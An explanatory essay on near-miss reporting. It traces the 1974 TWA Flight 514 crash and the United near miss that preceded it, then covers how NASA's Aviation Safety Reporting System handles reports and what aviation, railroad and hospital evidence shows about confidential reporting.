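# Near-miss reporting and the accident pyramid: learning about failures without waiting for accidents

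## What is a near miss, and why could it teach what an accident teaches?

A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, because of luck, recovery or a remaining safeguard. Airlines, railways and hospitals collect reports of near misses, hoping to learn from them what they would otherwise learn from accidents, and people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence share that hope. In the best-known aviation case, two crews flying into Washington in the autumn of 1974 made much the same mistake in the same place, and one of the crews was killed.

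### Two flights into Dulles

On the morning of 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and the captain of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound there from Columbus, Ohio, diverted to Dulles International Airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975). The aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, about 44 nautical miles out, when the controller cleared it "for the approach", meaning the crew could begin the published procedure for landing on runway 12. He gave no minimum altitude. The captain said 1,800 feet was the lowest they could go, and the first officer started down at once. Within about six minutes the aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles short of Dulles, killing all 92 people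 on board.

The crew's chart showed the approach from above and from the side. The view from above gave 3,400 feet as the minimum on the leg from a radio beacon called Front Royal to a point called Round Hill, and 1,800 feet was safe only beyond Round Hill. The side view left out Round Hill and gave 1,800 feet at a point six miles from the beacon at Dulles. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure on the way down but decided it did not apply to him, because he was not flying that leg and believed that a controller would not clear him for an approach while high ground lay in the way.

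Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had also descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before Round Hill, and had landed safely. The NTSB did not name the airline, but *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an article in the aviation safety newsletter CALLBACK, identified it as United. The flight was at night, according to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, and the pilots discovered their error only after landing. The captain explained that he had thought the clearance authorised an immediate descent, had looked at the side view, and had overlooked the 3,400-foot figure.

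Both captains took a clearance without an altitude as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, though one missed the higher figure and the other saw it but found a reason to disregard it. The difference that led to separate outcomes seems to have been small. Flight 514 sank in turbulent air, for reasons the NTSB could not fully establish, and struck treetops at about 1,675 feet, only 125 feet below the captain's intended altitude. The United crew also reached 1,800 feet too early but did not crash, and the investigators recorded no alarm or controller's call that rescued them.

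### Who knew, and who did not

The crew reported through the Flight Safety Awareness Program, which United had started in January 1974 to let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment by the company. A United representative then contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and would watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. United concluded that it did not need to send any recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, and sent a notice to its own crews instead.

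The chart test was less reassuring than it looks. If one pilot in ten would misread a chart, five pilots picked at random will all read it correctly about 59% of the time. Pilots also probably study a chart more carefully when the safety office asks them to do so on the ground than when they are busy flying.

The notice was good. It reminded crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally "put the flightcrew on their own", which contradicts the belief TWA's captain acted on. But it went only to United's pilots, and it is impossible to say whether it would have saved Flight 514 if TWA's crew had received it. Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that grew out of the crash, said in *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that United had told the FAA and that the agency did not know what to do with the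 information. The NTSB, writing within a year of the crash, described only the contact with the tower and the decision to recommend nothing. The NTSB's version is probably more reliable because it was written so much closer to the events. Either way, the FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures around airports, and witnesses testified that people kept quiet for fear of punishment. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs with FAA money, began work in April 1976 to fill that gap.

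TWA already knew about the underlying problem. In July 1970 it had written to the FAA about clearances that lacked an altitude, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The US Air Force had raised a similar question in 1967. By 1974 the controllers' handbook did require an altitude restriction where terrain made one necessary, but only for "radar arrivals", a term it did not define, and the controller did not regard Flight 514 as a radar arrival. But TWA had not heard that an airline crew had actually descended too early at Dulles using this chart, and news of a real event is much harder to put aside than a letter about terminology.

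### The terms

Flight 514 was an accident, an event that did cause injury, death or major damage. US law defines the term similarly. Under *§ 830.2 Definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an aircraft accident requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time the first person boards for the flight and the time the last person leaves. An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". United's descent fits that definition, but so do many less serious events, so some countries define a narrower class. Singapore's Ministry of Transport, in its *Definition of aviation accident serious incident and incident*, reserves "serious incident" for cases with a high probability of an accident.

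"Near miss" also refers only to the dangerous part of the larger class, and deciding which events belong there requires a judgement about something that did not happen. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) describes near accidents as events that "under slightly different circumstances, could have resulted in harm", but leaves open how slight the difference must be. The United flight is an easy case, since a little less height might have been enough to cause harm. A harder case is another airline's flight that was cleared for the same approach about half an hour before the TWA crash, also without an altitude. The pilot asked what the minimum was. The controller told him and offered to guide the flight down by radar, and it landed normally. Safety officers might disagree about whether that was a near miss or just a pilot doing his job.

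That pilot certainly met a hazard, a condition that can cause harm whether or not any event has yet occurred. The ambiguous clearance and the incomplete side view were both hazards before anyone misread them. His question acted as a barrier, which is anything that stops a sequence of events from ending in harm, such as an alarm, a rule, a device or a person. Flight 514 had barriers too, but they worked too late. A warning horn sounded seven seconds before impact and again one second before. The controller saw a reading of 2,000 feet on his display and called the crew, but the plane had already hit the mountain.

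A precursor is an event or condition in a sequence that could end in an accident. The clearance that Flight 514 received at 44 miles was one. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) acknowledged that some people use the term only for the events immediately before an accident, while others include changes in an organisation or its culture. Under the wider definition, the FAA's slow response to TWA's letter might also count.

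### Why a near miss is cheaper evidence

Near misses let investigators learn about failures without anyone having to die. William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, gave further reasons for studying them in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Accidents are rare, so investigators have few to compare. The pilots are often dead, and those who survive have good reason to say little, because admitting a mistake can have legal and financial consequences. Incidents are far more frequent, and their crews survive. Most incidents create no liability, so the people involved will usually talk if someone protects them.

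The two Dulles flights support this. To explain why TWA's captain descended, the NTSB had to work backwards from a cockpit recording, a flight data trace and other pilots' testimony about what such a clearance meant to them. Somebody asked United's captain why he had descended, and his answer, which was essentially the same, was available in October, before the TWA crash.

Unlike accidents, near misses also end in success. Reynard described how ASRS analysts record the "recovery" factors in each report, their best account of why the event did not become an accident. The pilot who asked for the minimum altitude is a clear example, and the NTSB cited his question as the reaction it would expect of any pilot in doubt. An investigator with only the wreckage of Flight 514 would have had less reason to think that a single question could prevent such an accident.

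But someone has to notice a near miss before anyone can learn from it, and the United crew noticed theirs only because they went back over the approach after landing. People also investigate near misses less thoroughly than accidents, which explains some of the difference in what the two teach. The crash led to 14 safety recommendations and a public hearing that ran for almost four weeks. The hearing uncovered matters that United's short inquiry had missed, including the undefined terms in the controllers' handbook.

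### Mechanisms and rates

People who recommend near-miss reporting tend to claim both that a near miss can reveal a failure mechanism and that counts of near misses predict the rate of accidents. A failure mechanism is the process by which a system comes to fail, described well enough to say when it will happen again. The two claims need quite different evidence, but it is easy to treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

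One event can reveal a mechanism, without any count of similar events. United's single report showed that a crew could take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend, find 1,800 feet on the side view, and fly below the safe altitude miles too early. Anyone who understood that could predict that the mistake could recur when a crew received the same kind of clearance far from the airport, with no altitude attached.

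The same report could not have been used to predict a rate, because nobody knew how many other crews had descended early at Dulles without realising it, or had realised it and kept quiet. According to the NASA paper on ASRS, voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, "although they are sometimes treated as such". Even with a complete count, a forecaster would also need the chance of progression, the probability that an event of a given kind ends in serious harm, which can change while the count stays the same. After the crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft is approaching terrain too fast. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, this device and its successor helped cut crashes of controllable aircraft into terrain from one in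 every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. A crew with such an alarm can misread a clearance as easily as before, but is much less likely to die as a result. A forecast that multiplied new near misses by the old chance of progression would therefore be far too high.

Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, valued incident reports for what they reveal about how failures happen. In a remark quoted in Becky Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), he said their value lies in careful study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events". That may be too strong for industries with fuller records than voluntary reports, but it shows that someone can value near misses highly without trusting the totals.

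### How many warnings come first?

The chance that an event progresses to an accident also determines how many near misses there are to learn from. Suppose that events of one kind happen one after another, each independent of the others and each with the same probability *p* of ending in an accident. The probability that the first *n* events all end harmlessly is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 1 in 300, close to the ratio of serious to harmless events made famous by the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich. The probability that at least 100 harmless events come before the first accident is (299/300)¹⁰⁰, or about 72%, and there is an even chance that the first accident happens by about the 208th event. An organisation will then very likely have dozens of chances to find the mechanism and fix it. If *p* is instead 1 in 2, half of all first accidents come without warning, because the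 first event is the accident.

| Chance of progression | First event is the accident | Average number of harmless events before the first accident | Even odds of an accident by | At least 10 harmless events come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 299 | 208th event | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 9 | 7th event | 35% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 1 | 1st event | 0.1% |

Near misses are therefore plentiful only where most events end harmlessly. Where a failure usually does its damage as soon as it occurs, waiting for a near miss is not much better than waiting for the accident. These figures also assume that people recognise and report every harmless event, so fewer warnings, perhaps far fewer, will reach anyone who can act on them.

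The assumption of independence also matters, because events that share a cause bunch together. On 1 December 1974, the winds that closed National sent flights to Dulles, where at least three airline crews dealt with the runway 12 approach within about seven hours: the one that asked for the minimum altitude, Flight 514, and one that afternoon whose captain knew the terrain and stayed high until he was close in. A long quiet period can end in several such events on one day, with no time to learn from the first before the next.

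It is even harder to work backwards from a record of harmless events to the chance that such an event becomes an accident. Suppose an organisation has recorded 100 harmless events of some kind and no accident. If the chance of each one becoming an accident were 1 in 10,000, that record would be almost certain. If the chance were 3 in 100, the same record would still occur about one time in twenty. The second chance is 300 times the first, yet the record cannot firmly rule out either. Even so, a close reading of any one of the 100 reports might explain how the accident would happen.

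## How does the Aviation Safety Reporting System turn a report into a correction?

Somebody has to collect such reports, read them closely and pass the findings on to people who can act on them. The FAA first tried to do this itself after the crash of Flight 514, with little success.

### Why the FAA handed the work to NASA

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a circular dated 9 May, asked pilots, controllers and anyone else who used the airspace to report hazards to the agency's headquarters in Washington. If someone involved in a violation of the rules reported it within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

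The terms were generous, but the reports went to the FAA, which could take away a pilot's licence. The form asked for a name and a signature, and anyone who wanted anonymity had to tick a box. This was odd, because the FAA said in the same circular that it had learned from an earlier programme on near midair collisions how much people's willingness to report depended on anonymity.

Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme. Eisenbraun's (1980) law journal history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traced their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. People who had supplied information for the study believed that the FAA had kept the data from them and manipulated or omitted some of it. Eisenbraun also quotes a pilots' magazine, which said that citizens were "reluctant to work with the cops who might punish them".

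So the FAA turned to NASA, and the two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and it wanted the reports because scientists at its Ames Research Center in California were studying human error in aviation. The aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members once the FAA accepted that the database would not identify airlines or aircraft models. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

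The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to Eisenbraun. The waiver had hardly changed, and a prompt report still protected everyone involved in an incident. The main causes of the increase were therefore probably the change of host and the firmer promise of confidentiality, though the organisations' endorsement must have helped too.

The FAA and NASA have divided their powers in much the same way for fifty years. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA funds the system and offers reporters protection from penalties, while NASA receives the reports, analyses them and sends out the results. NASA pays for the director itself to secure the system's independence, according to a presentation by NASA (2017). Only the FAA can fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and NASA cannot grant immunity. Reynard wrote that NASA had always treated the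 waiver of penalties as a matter between the FAA and the aviation community.

An airline can also run a reporting system for its own staff, as United did in 1974. NASA's paper *ASRS* lists some weaknesses of that arrangement. Fear of liability can distort what people report, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. If the company doesn't share its reports, other airlines learn nothing from them, as happened before Flight 514. NASA now accepts reports that airlines forward from their internal programmes.

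### What a reporter gets in return

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means that the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" means that a person who reports a violation escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns about the violation another way. He thought a reporting system could conceivably start without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

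Suppose a pilot flies below a minimum altitude by mistake, and a controller notices and tells the FAA. The FAA can investigate and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But under the current circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will impose no fine and suspend no licence if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
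- The FAA has not found, in any enforcement action, that the pilot committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

A pilot can file any number of reports, but a formal finding counts against the five-year condition, so the waiver will rarely protect the same person twice in quick succession. The United crew of October 1974 would probably have qualified, because their descent was a mistake, it harmed nobody, and the wording about awareness allows for an error that pilots discover only after landing.

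Neither kind of protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. What a person can safely report therefore depends on the legal definition of an accident. A pilot who reports that two aircraft almost touched on the ground keeps the protection, but would lose it if they had touched and the damage was substantial.

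### The dispute of 1979

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver of penalties but keep reporters anonymous. Eisenbraun recorded the arguments people then made in letters and at a congressional hearing.

Bond reasoned that anonymity already protected pilots from their own reports, so the waiver only added protection from other evidence, even when a pilot had broken the rules in full public view. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also doubted that ASRS was worth much. His regional directors all said they had learned nothing significant from it, and he complained that much of its information was unverified and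 nearly a year old.

The aviation organisations replied that the system's designers had expected some abuse and that there had been very little. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory committee, cited a check of about 3,300 enquiries from the FAA to NASA about whether anyone had reported a particular incident. Only 175 matched a report, and 21 of those involved deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver did not cover. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee held the hearing, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within the 45 days allowed. He attributed another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

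Both sets of figures can be right. Very few reports involved enforcement, as Winant said, but Bond's 116 cases were about a quarter of the actions the FAA might have taken against airline pilots in those two years. If Burton's percentages apply to those cases, the waiver accounts for only about 37 of them.

Nobody could be sure whether people would keep reporting without the waiver. Bond pointed out that observers or third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error, and they presumably had less to fear. But ASRS was meant to find out why people made mistakes, and an observer can seldom explain that. Bond's opponents also cited a near midair collision programme that the FAA had run from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the programme ended. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because those reports went directly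 to the FAA.

The waiver was more important than Bond's reasoning allowed because pilots distrusted the FAA. Captain John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, spoke as though the FAA would use the reports themselves to build cases against pilots, which Bond had never proposed. A pilot who expects to be punished for a report is equally unlikely to write it whether or not that expectation is correct.

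The two sides reached a compromise that took effect on 1 July 1979. It kept the waiver, but only for people who had filed a report themselves and could prove it. The deadline for filing went from five days to ten. The FAA could now finish its investigation and record a violation, and it could refuse the waiver to people with an earlier violation. At first it could count violations back to the start of the programme in 1975, but it later limited this to five years. The FAA also wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations. According to Reynard, people generally agreed afterwards that the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the whole system.

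### What happens to a report

Reports reach NASA electronically or by post, and staff date-stamp each one. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then screen each report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, so they can often tell an odd event from a routine one. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they can prepare an alert at this stage.

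Next they bring together all the reports on the same event. The 1979 compromise made this step more important, because each crew member now has a reason to file separately. NASA's *LAX Taxiway Design Concerns* (2025) includes a record that combines reports from two pilots who had landed together at Los Angeles International Airport. They had turned off the runway at a high-speed exit and stopped with the nose possibly over the line that protects the next runway. Both had been anxious to get the tail clear of the runway behind them. One suggested that the chart carry a warning at every such exit, not just one. The other mentioned that the controller had made no comment, so without the reports there might have been no record of the event.

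Analysts put every report into a broad category but choose only some for full analysis. If an account is unclear, they telephone the reporter. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports in 1979 required a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those people. They have to call early because NASA soon detaches the strip with the reporter's name and contact details and sends it back without keeping a copy. The date stamp on the strip is the pilot's proof for the waiver.

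ASRS analysts cannot check a reporter's account with anyone else. Reynard explained that the system's mandate forbids it and that ASRS lacks the resources to investigate incidents. A finished record may therefore be only one person's version of events, clarified over the telephone.

After that, analysts remove any other details that could identify someone and code the event using a fixed set of categories, and staff check the coding. The record of the two pilots at Los Angeles gives only April 2025 as the date, between 6 a.m. and noon as the time, and "Commercial Fixed Wing" as the aircraft. NASA then adds the record to a public database and destroys the original report, so nobody can force it to name the reporter. But a researcher will also struggle to match the record with radar data or the weather at the time.

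### Alerts and replies

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA can write to whoever is responsible, even if the hazard has not yet caused an incident. It sends Alert Bulletins about urgent matters and For Your Information notices about less urgent ones, and it discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA's *LAX Taxiway C8 Restriction Charting* (2026) began with a captain who noticed that an electronic map omitted the wingspan limit for one taxiway. The following month NASA passed the report to the airport, the FAA and the map's publisher.

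In 2023 NASA sent Los Angeles a notice about taxiway markings, signs and charts. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards but that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. The representative said the airport would therefore repaint and enlarge the X on the pavement and move it closer to the edge of the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. NASA lists this as a success, although the reply does not prove that the airport did the work. The case still shows what a report can add, because an inspector who checked the markings against the standards would have found nothing wrong.

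An early case resembles the one at Dulles more closely. On a moonless night, a pilot approaching Las Vegas was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion. Worried about the terrain, he asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before a controller told him it was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this kind from Las Vegas. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there, as Eisenbraun recounts. Unlike United's notice in 1974, this warning reached the agency that could change the procedures.

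Most reports never lead to an alert. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the anniversary issue of CALLBACK, gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts. The proportion was much higher in the system's first quarter, when Billings and his colleagues recorded 130 alert bulletins from 1,464 reports.

| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert | Alerts per month |
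|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 | 11 | 43 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 928,282 | 1,556 | 597 | 13 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 | 36 |
| April 1976 to April 2026 | over 2.3 million | over 8,150 | about 280 | about 14 |

NASA received about 18 times as many reports in February 2026 as in an average month of the system's first quarter, but it sent slightly fewer alerts. (February may have been a quiet month, since NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.) A report can be useful without leading to an alert. A pilot who mishears an altitude may have a lot to teach other pilots, but there may be no sign or chart to fix. In the early years, analysts issued a bulletin only if a report was credible, the risk did not come from somebody's negligence, and a feasible solution existed. Many reports also describe the same event as another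 report, or a hazard that NASA has already raised. The number of analysts may limit the number of alerts too, and it is unclear how much each of these reasons matters.

The mix of people filing reports has changed too. Controllers supplied 44.5% of reports in the late 1970s, almost as many as pilots, but 3% in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots supplied 53% that month. Controllers now have a separate reporting programme with its own protections, which probably explains much of the fall.

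A report that leads to no alert can still be useful. NASA's staff search the database on behalf of investigators and regulators, and can analyse an urgent question for a government agency in two to ten working days. They also publish extracts from reports in CALLBACK, so pilots can correct their own habits without waiting for a procedure to change.

### No power to order a change

NASA cannot make an airport, an airline or the FAA act on an alert. In each alert, NASA states that ASRS lacks the details to judge whether the report is accurate or how serious the problem is. It asks the recipient to evaluate the report and send feedback, but the recipient doesn't have to reply. In the system's first quarter, NASA received replies to 108 of its 130 bulletins, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action.

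This weakness is deliberate. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, by former director Linda Connell, explains that ASRS "does not monitor or demand corrective action" because it has to stay neutral among aviation's many factions, and even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. If NASA pressed an airport to rebuild a taxiway, for example, it would be taking a side between the pilots who complained and the managers who would have to pay. It would also need to prove that the complaint was justified, which it could hardly do without questioning other people about an event whose reporter it had promised to protect.

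The drawback of this arrangement is clearest when a hazard persists. On 3 June 2025 NASA sent out the two pilots' report about the fast exit at Los Angeles. A controller there also reported an event from April, the same month as the pilots' landing. The controller had cleared an aircraft for take-off, then noticed that another, which had just landed on the parallel runway, had rolled past the stopping line and was on or close to the departure runway. The controller cancelled the take-off. According to the controller's manager, there had been at least ten such events in the year since the airport built two of these exits. The controller wrote that warnings to pilots were not enough and that managers needed to look seriously at the signs, markings and lighting. On 17 July NASA passed on the controller's report in an Alert Bulletin, the strongest measure available to it, with the June notice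 attached.

Another report from the same runway followed in the autumn, in NASA's *LAX Taxiway Signage, Markings and Lighting* (2025). A controller told a captain who had landed at night in September to hurry off the runway at exit V. The captain took the next exit, which according to his chart had to be V, but it was exit Y, which the airport had closed. Y no longer appeared on the chart, but its sign was still up and a painted line still led onto it from the runway. The controller had to send the aircraft back onto the runway. The next day an airport employee told the captain that many pilots had had trouble there and that the signs needed to come down.

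## What has confidential reporting been shown to achieve?

Individual reports have led an airport to promise clearer taxiway markings and the FAA to change descent procedures. Showing that a reporting system has made a whole industry safer is much harder, and nobody seems to have done so for aviation.

### What NASA credits to ASRS

In the anniversary issue of CALLBACK, NASA credits ASRS with a part in several well-known changes in aviation. One is crew resource management, a style of training that took shape around 1979. It teaches crews to use what everyone on board knows, so that a first officer who spots a mistake speaks up and the captain listens. Another is the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during taxi, take-off, landing and most other flying below 10,000 feet. NASA also mentions TCAS, the equipment that warns pilots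 of a possible collision with another aircraft, and the renaming of the "pilot not flying" as the "pilot monitoring".

The reports probably helped, since few other sources explained mistakes in pilots' own words. But NASA does not identify the reports that mattered or the people who used them, and accidents were also giving reasons to make the same changes. In 1974 an Eastern Air Lines crew chatted about politics and used cars on the approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed short of the runway. In 1978 a United crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was preoccupied with a landing gear problem. Engineers had been working on collision warnings since the 1950s. Regulators and airlines might well have made most of these changes without ASRS, though perhaps later.

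NASA concedes in the same newsletter that "incidents and accidents prevented are unknowable". One reason is that ASRS started across the whole country at once, leaving no US airlines without it for comparison, and many other things about flying improved over the same decades. Corrie (1997) reports in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA and NASA evaluated the programme in the 1990s and found that it needed improvements. But a review of how well the programme runs cannot establish whether it has made flying safer.

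### Four railroads that tried it

Railroads allow a better test, because some joined a similar system and others did not. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. An outside body, now NASA, receives the reports and removes the names, as in aviation. A team of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector at the railroad then reviews the reports for causes and recommends fixes.

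*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites for five years each. Two were parts of freight railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two were passenger railroads, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. The evaluators reported the results by site number.

| Site | Derailments measured | Change at the site | Change at the comparison site |
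|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caused by human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (−41%) | 2.15 to 2.35 (+9%, not significant) |
| 2 | Caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 to 0.56 (−30%) | None |
| 3 | All in the yard, per month | 3.2 to 2.6 (−20%, not significant) | None |
| 4 | All, per year | 22 to 15 (−32%) | 391 to 234 (−40%) |

The best evidence comes from Site 1. Workers there reported many problems that could cause derailments, and the railroad's responses included installing a camera in the yard and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. Derailments caused by human error then fell by 41%, while there was no significant change at a site of similar size under the same senior manager. But Site 1's rate started at more than twice the comparison site's and was still higher at the end, so part of the fall may just have been a return to normal after an unusually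 bad period.

Interviews at Site 2 suggested how reporting might have prevented derailments. A train that runs through a switch set the wrong way damages it, and the next train may derail. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves so that managers would not find out, but did not always succeed. Once C3RS protected them from discipline, they told a manager, who had the switch fixed. Derailments of this kind were 30% less frequent in months of active use than in the other months, even though the snow was worse during the programme. The evaluators decided afterwards which months counted as active, which weakens the figure. The benefit seems to have come from the prompt repairs. The team at the railroad also recommended ways to stop crews running through switches, but crews went on doing it.

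Derailments fell by 32% at Site 4, but they fell by 40% in the parts of the same railroad outside the programme. Without that comparison, the result at Site 4 would look like a success. At Site 3, nobody can tell whether reporting contributed to the smaller fall, especially as the site was running another safety programme at the time.

The evaluation has other weaknesses. The FRA paid for it, and one of its authors worked there. The evaluators also used a different measure of derailments at each site, based partly on what staff said had improved. Choosing measures this way makes it easier to find an improvement by chance. They found no reliable way to measure whether C3RS reduced speeding, although speeding was the most common subject of reports. The results from the first two sites make it fairly likely that confidential reporting can reduce derailments when people act on the reports, but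 the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Later evaluations have added little on this point. The Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), found that only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined the close call reporting system by August 2022. Railroads that volunteer may well differ from the rest in other ways. Multer, Safar and colleagues found in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2024) that members sometimes had lower accident rates than other railroads, but not consistently, and they could not rule out other causes. Of 232 fixes that railroads had made, they classed about 71% as administrative or symbolic, such as written notices, new procedures and signs, and only 16% as engineering changes.

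The large freight railroads agreed to join in 2023. At one of them, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that many workers doubted the promise of confidentiality and that reports often lacked detail. It did not measure accidents. It also found that the team at one terminal had replaced some outdated terminology there but had not proposed changing it elsewhere, although the team agreed when asked that other terminals probably had the same problem. United's 1974 notice had similarly gone only to its own pilots.

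### Why the number of reports is not a rate

These programmes are harder to evaluate because the number of reports doesn't measure the amount of danger. At Site 1, records of trains running through switches rose from about 0.3 a month to 2.8 a month, although derailments there had fallen. A manager who treated those records as a measure of danger would have concluded that the yard had become nine times as dangerous in this respect. Ranney and colleagues warned railroads that such counts may rise simply because workers have become more open.

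ASRS has a similar problem. According to Corrie, it received about 32,000 reports a year in the late 1990s. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that estimates the burden of its reporting forms, gives an expected total of 126,000 for ASRS, but 107,100 of those were to come from airlines that forward their own employees' reports. The total has roughly quadrupled, but if most reports in the 1990s came straight from the people who wrote them, as seems likely, the number of direct reports has fallen by about 40%. Neither change is much evidence of whether flying has become more dangerous.

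A fall in reports can be just as misleading. C3RS reports dropped by 64% between 2019 and 2020, as the pandemic cut train services and railroads lost staff who knew how the system worked.

The mix of reporters also skews the data. In February 2026 flight attendants sent ASRS 1,302 reports and mechanics sent 260, but this difference is very unlikely to mean that cabins are five times as hazardous as maintenance hangars. The waiver of penalties creates another bias. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file, because a controller may have seen the error on radar, while a pilot who notices a confusing chart and avoids the mistake has no penalty to escape. Reports therefore probably over-represent errors that somebody else could detect. NASA expects that it would lose a significant amount of data if reporters lost their protection.

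Hospitals keep detailed records of every patient, so researchers can check how much voluntary reporting misses, which is rarely possible elsewhere. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm to patients in 795 records from three hospitals. Reviewers who searched the charts systematically for signs of harm found 354 events, and an automated screen of hospital data found 35. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four, about 1% of the 393 events in the study (California Healthline, *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds*). None of the four deaths found in the chart review was among the voluntary reports.

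Patients were harmed in these events, so in aviation terms they were accidents. Staff might report near misses more readily, because nobody was hurt, or less readily, because nobody would notice if they kept quiet. Three hospitals are also too few to give a general figure. Still, if a reporting system can miss 99% of the harm in a hospital, a small change in people's willingness to report could easily affect the number of reports more than any real change in safety.

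### Reading instead of counting

Charles Billings, who helped to found ASRS and valued its narratives above its totals, accepted that people under-report but was "not at all sure that that is the critical problem". *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes this from a 1998 paper in which he advised doctors who wanted a similar system. He thought medicine already had plenty of signs that things were going wrong but lacked agreement on how strong a signal had to be before somebody acted.

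The early case at Las Vegas shows why this makes sense. Two reports of low clearances were enough for NASA to alert the FAA, and knowing whether the true number was 20 or 200 would have made little difference. A count of "altitude problems" would also have mixed these clearances with errors by pilots who misheard a number or set an instrument wrongly, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

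The railroad trials offer some support for Billings. Site 4 produced more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site but showed no measurable effect on derailments. Some of its workers seemed to want protection from discipline more than to explain what had happened. Ranney and colleagues concluded that detailed reports matter more than numerous ones. But this is only one site, and local union members there did not help carry out the fixes, which may have mattered just as much.

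Health care has tried the opposite approach, and by the mid-2010s the national system for England and Wales was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argued that hospitals had copied the visible parts of aviation's system and neglected the work that makes it useful. They had spent fifteen years on online forms, databases and classification schemes. A summary of the article, published under the same title on the patient-safety website pslhub, includes the line "We collect too much and do too little." Macrae wanted health services to put their effort into investigating incidents and changing practice.

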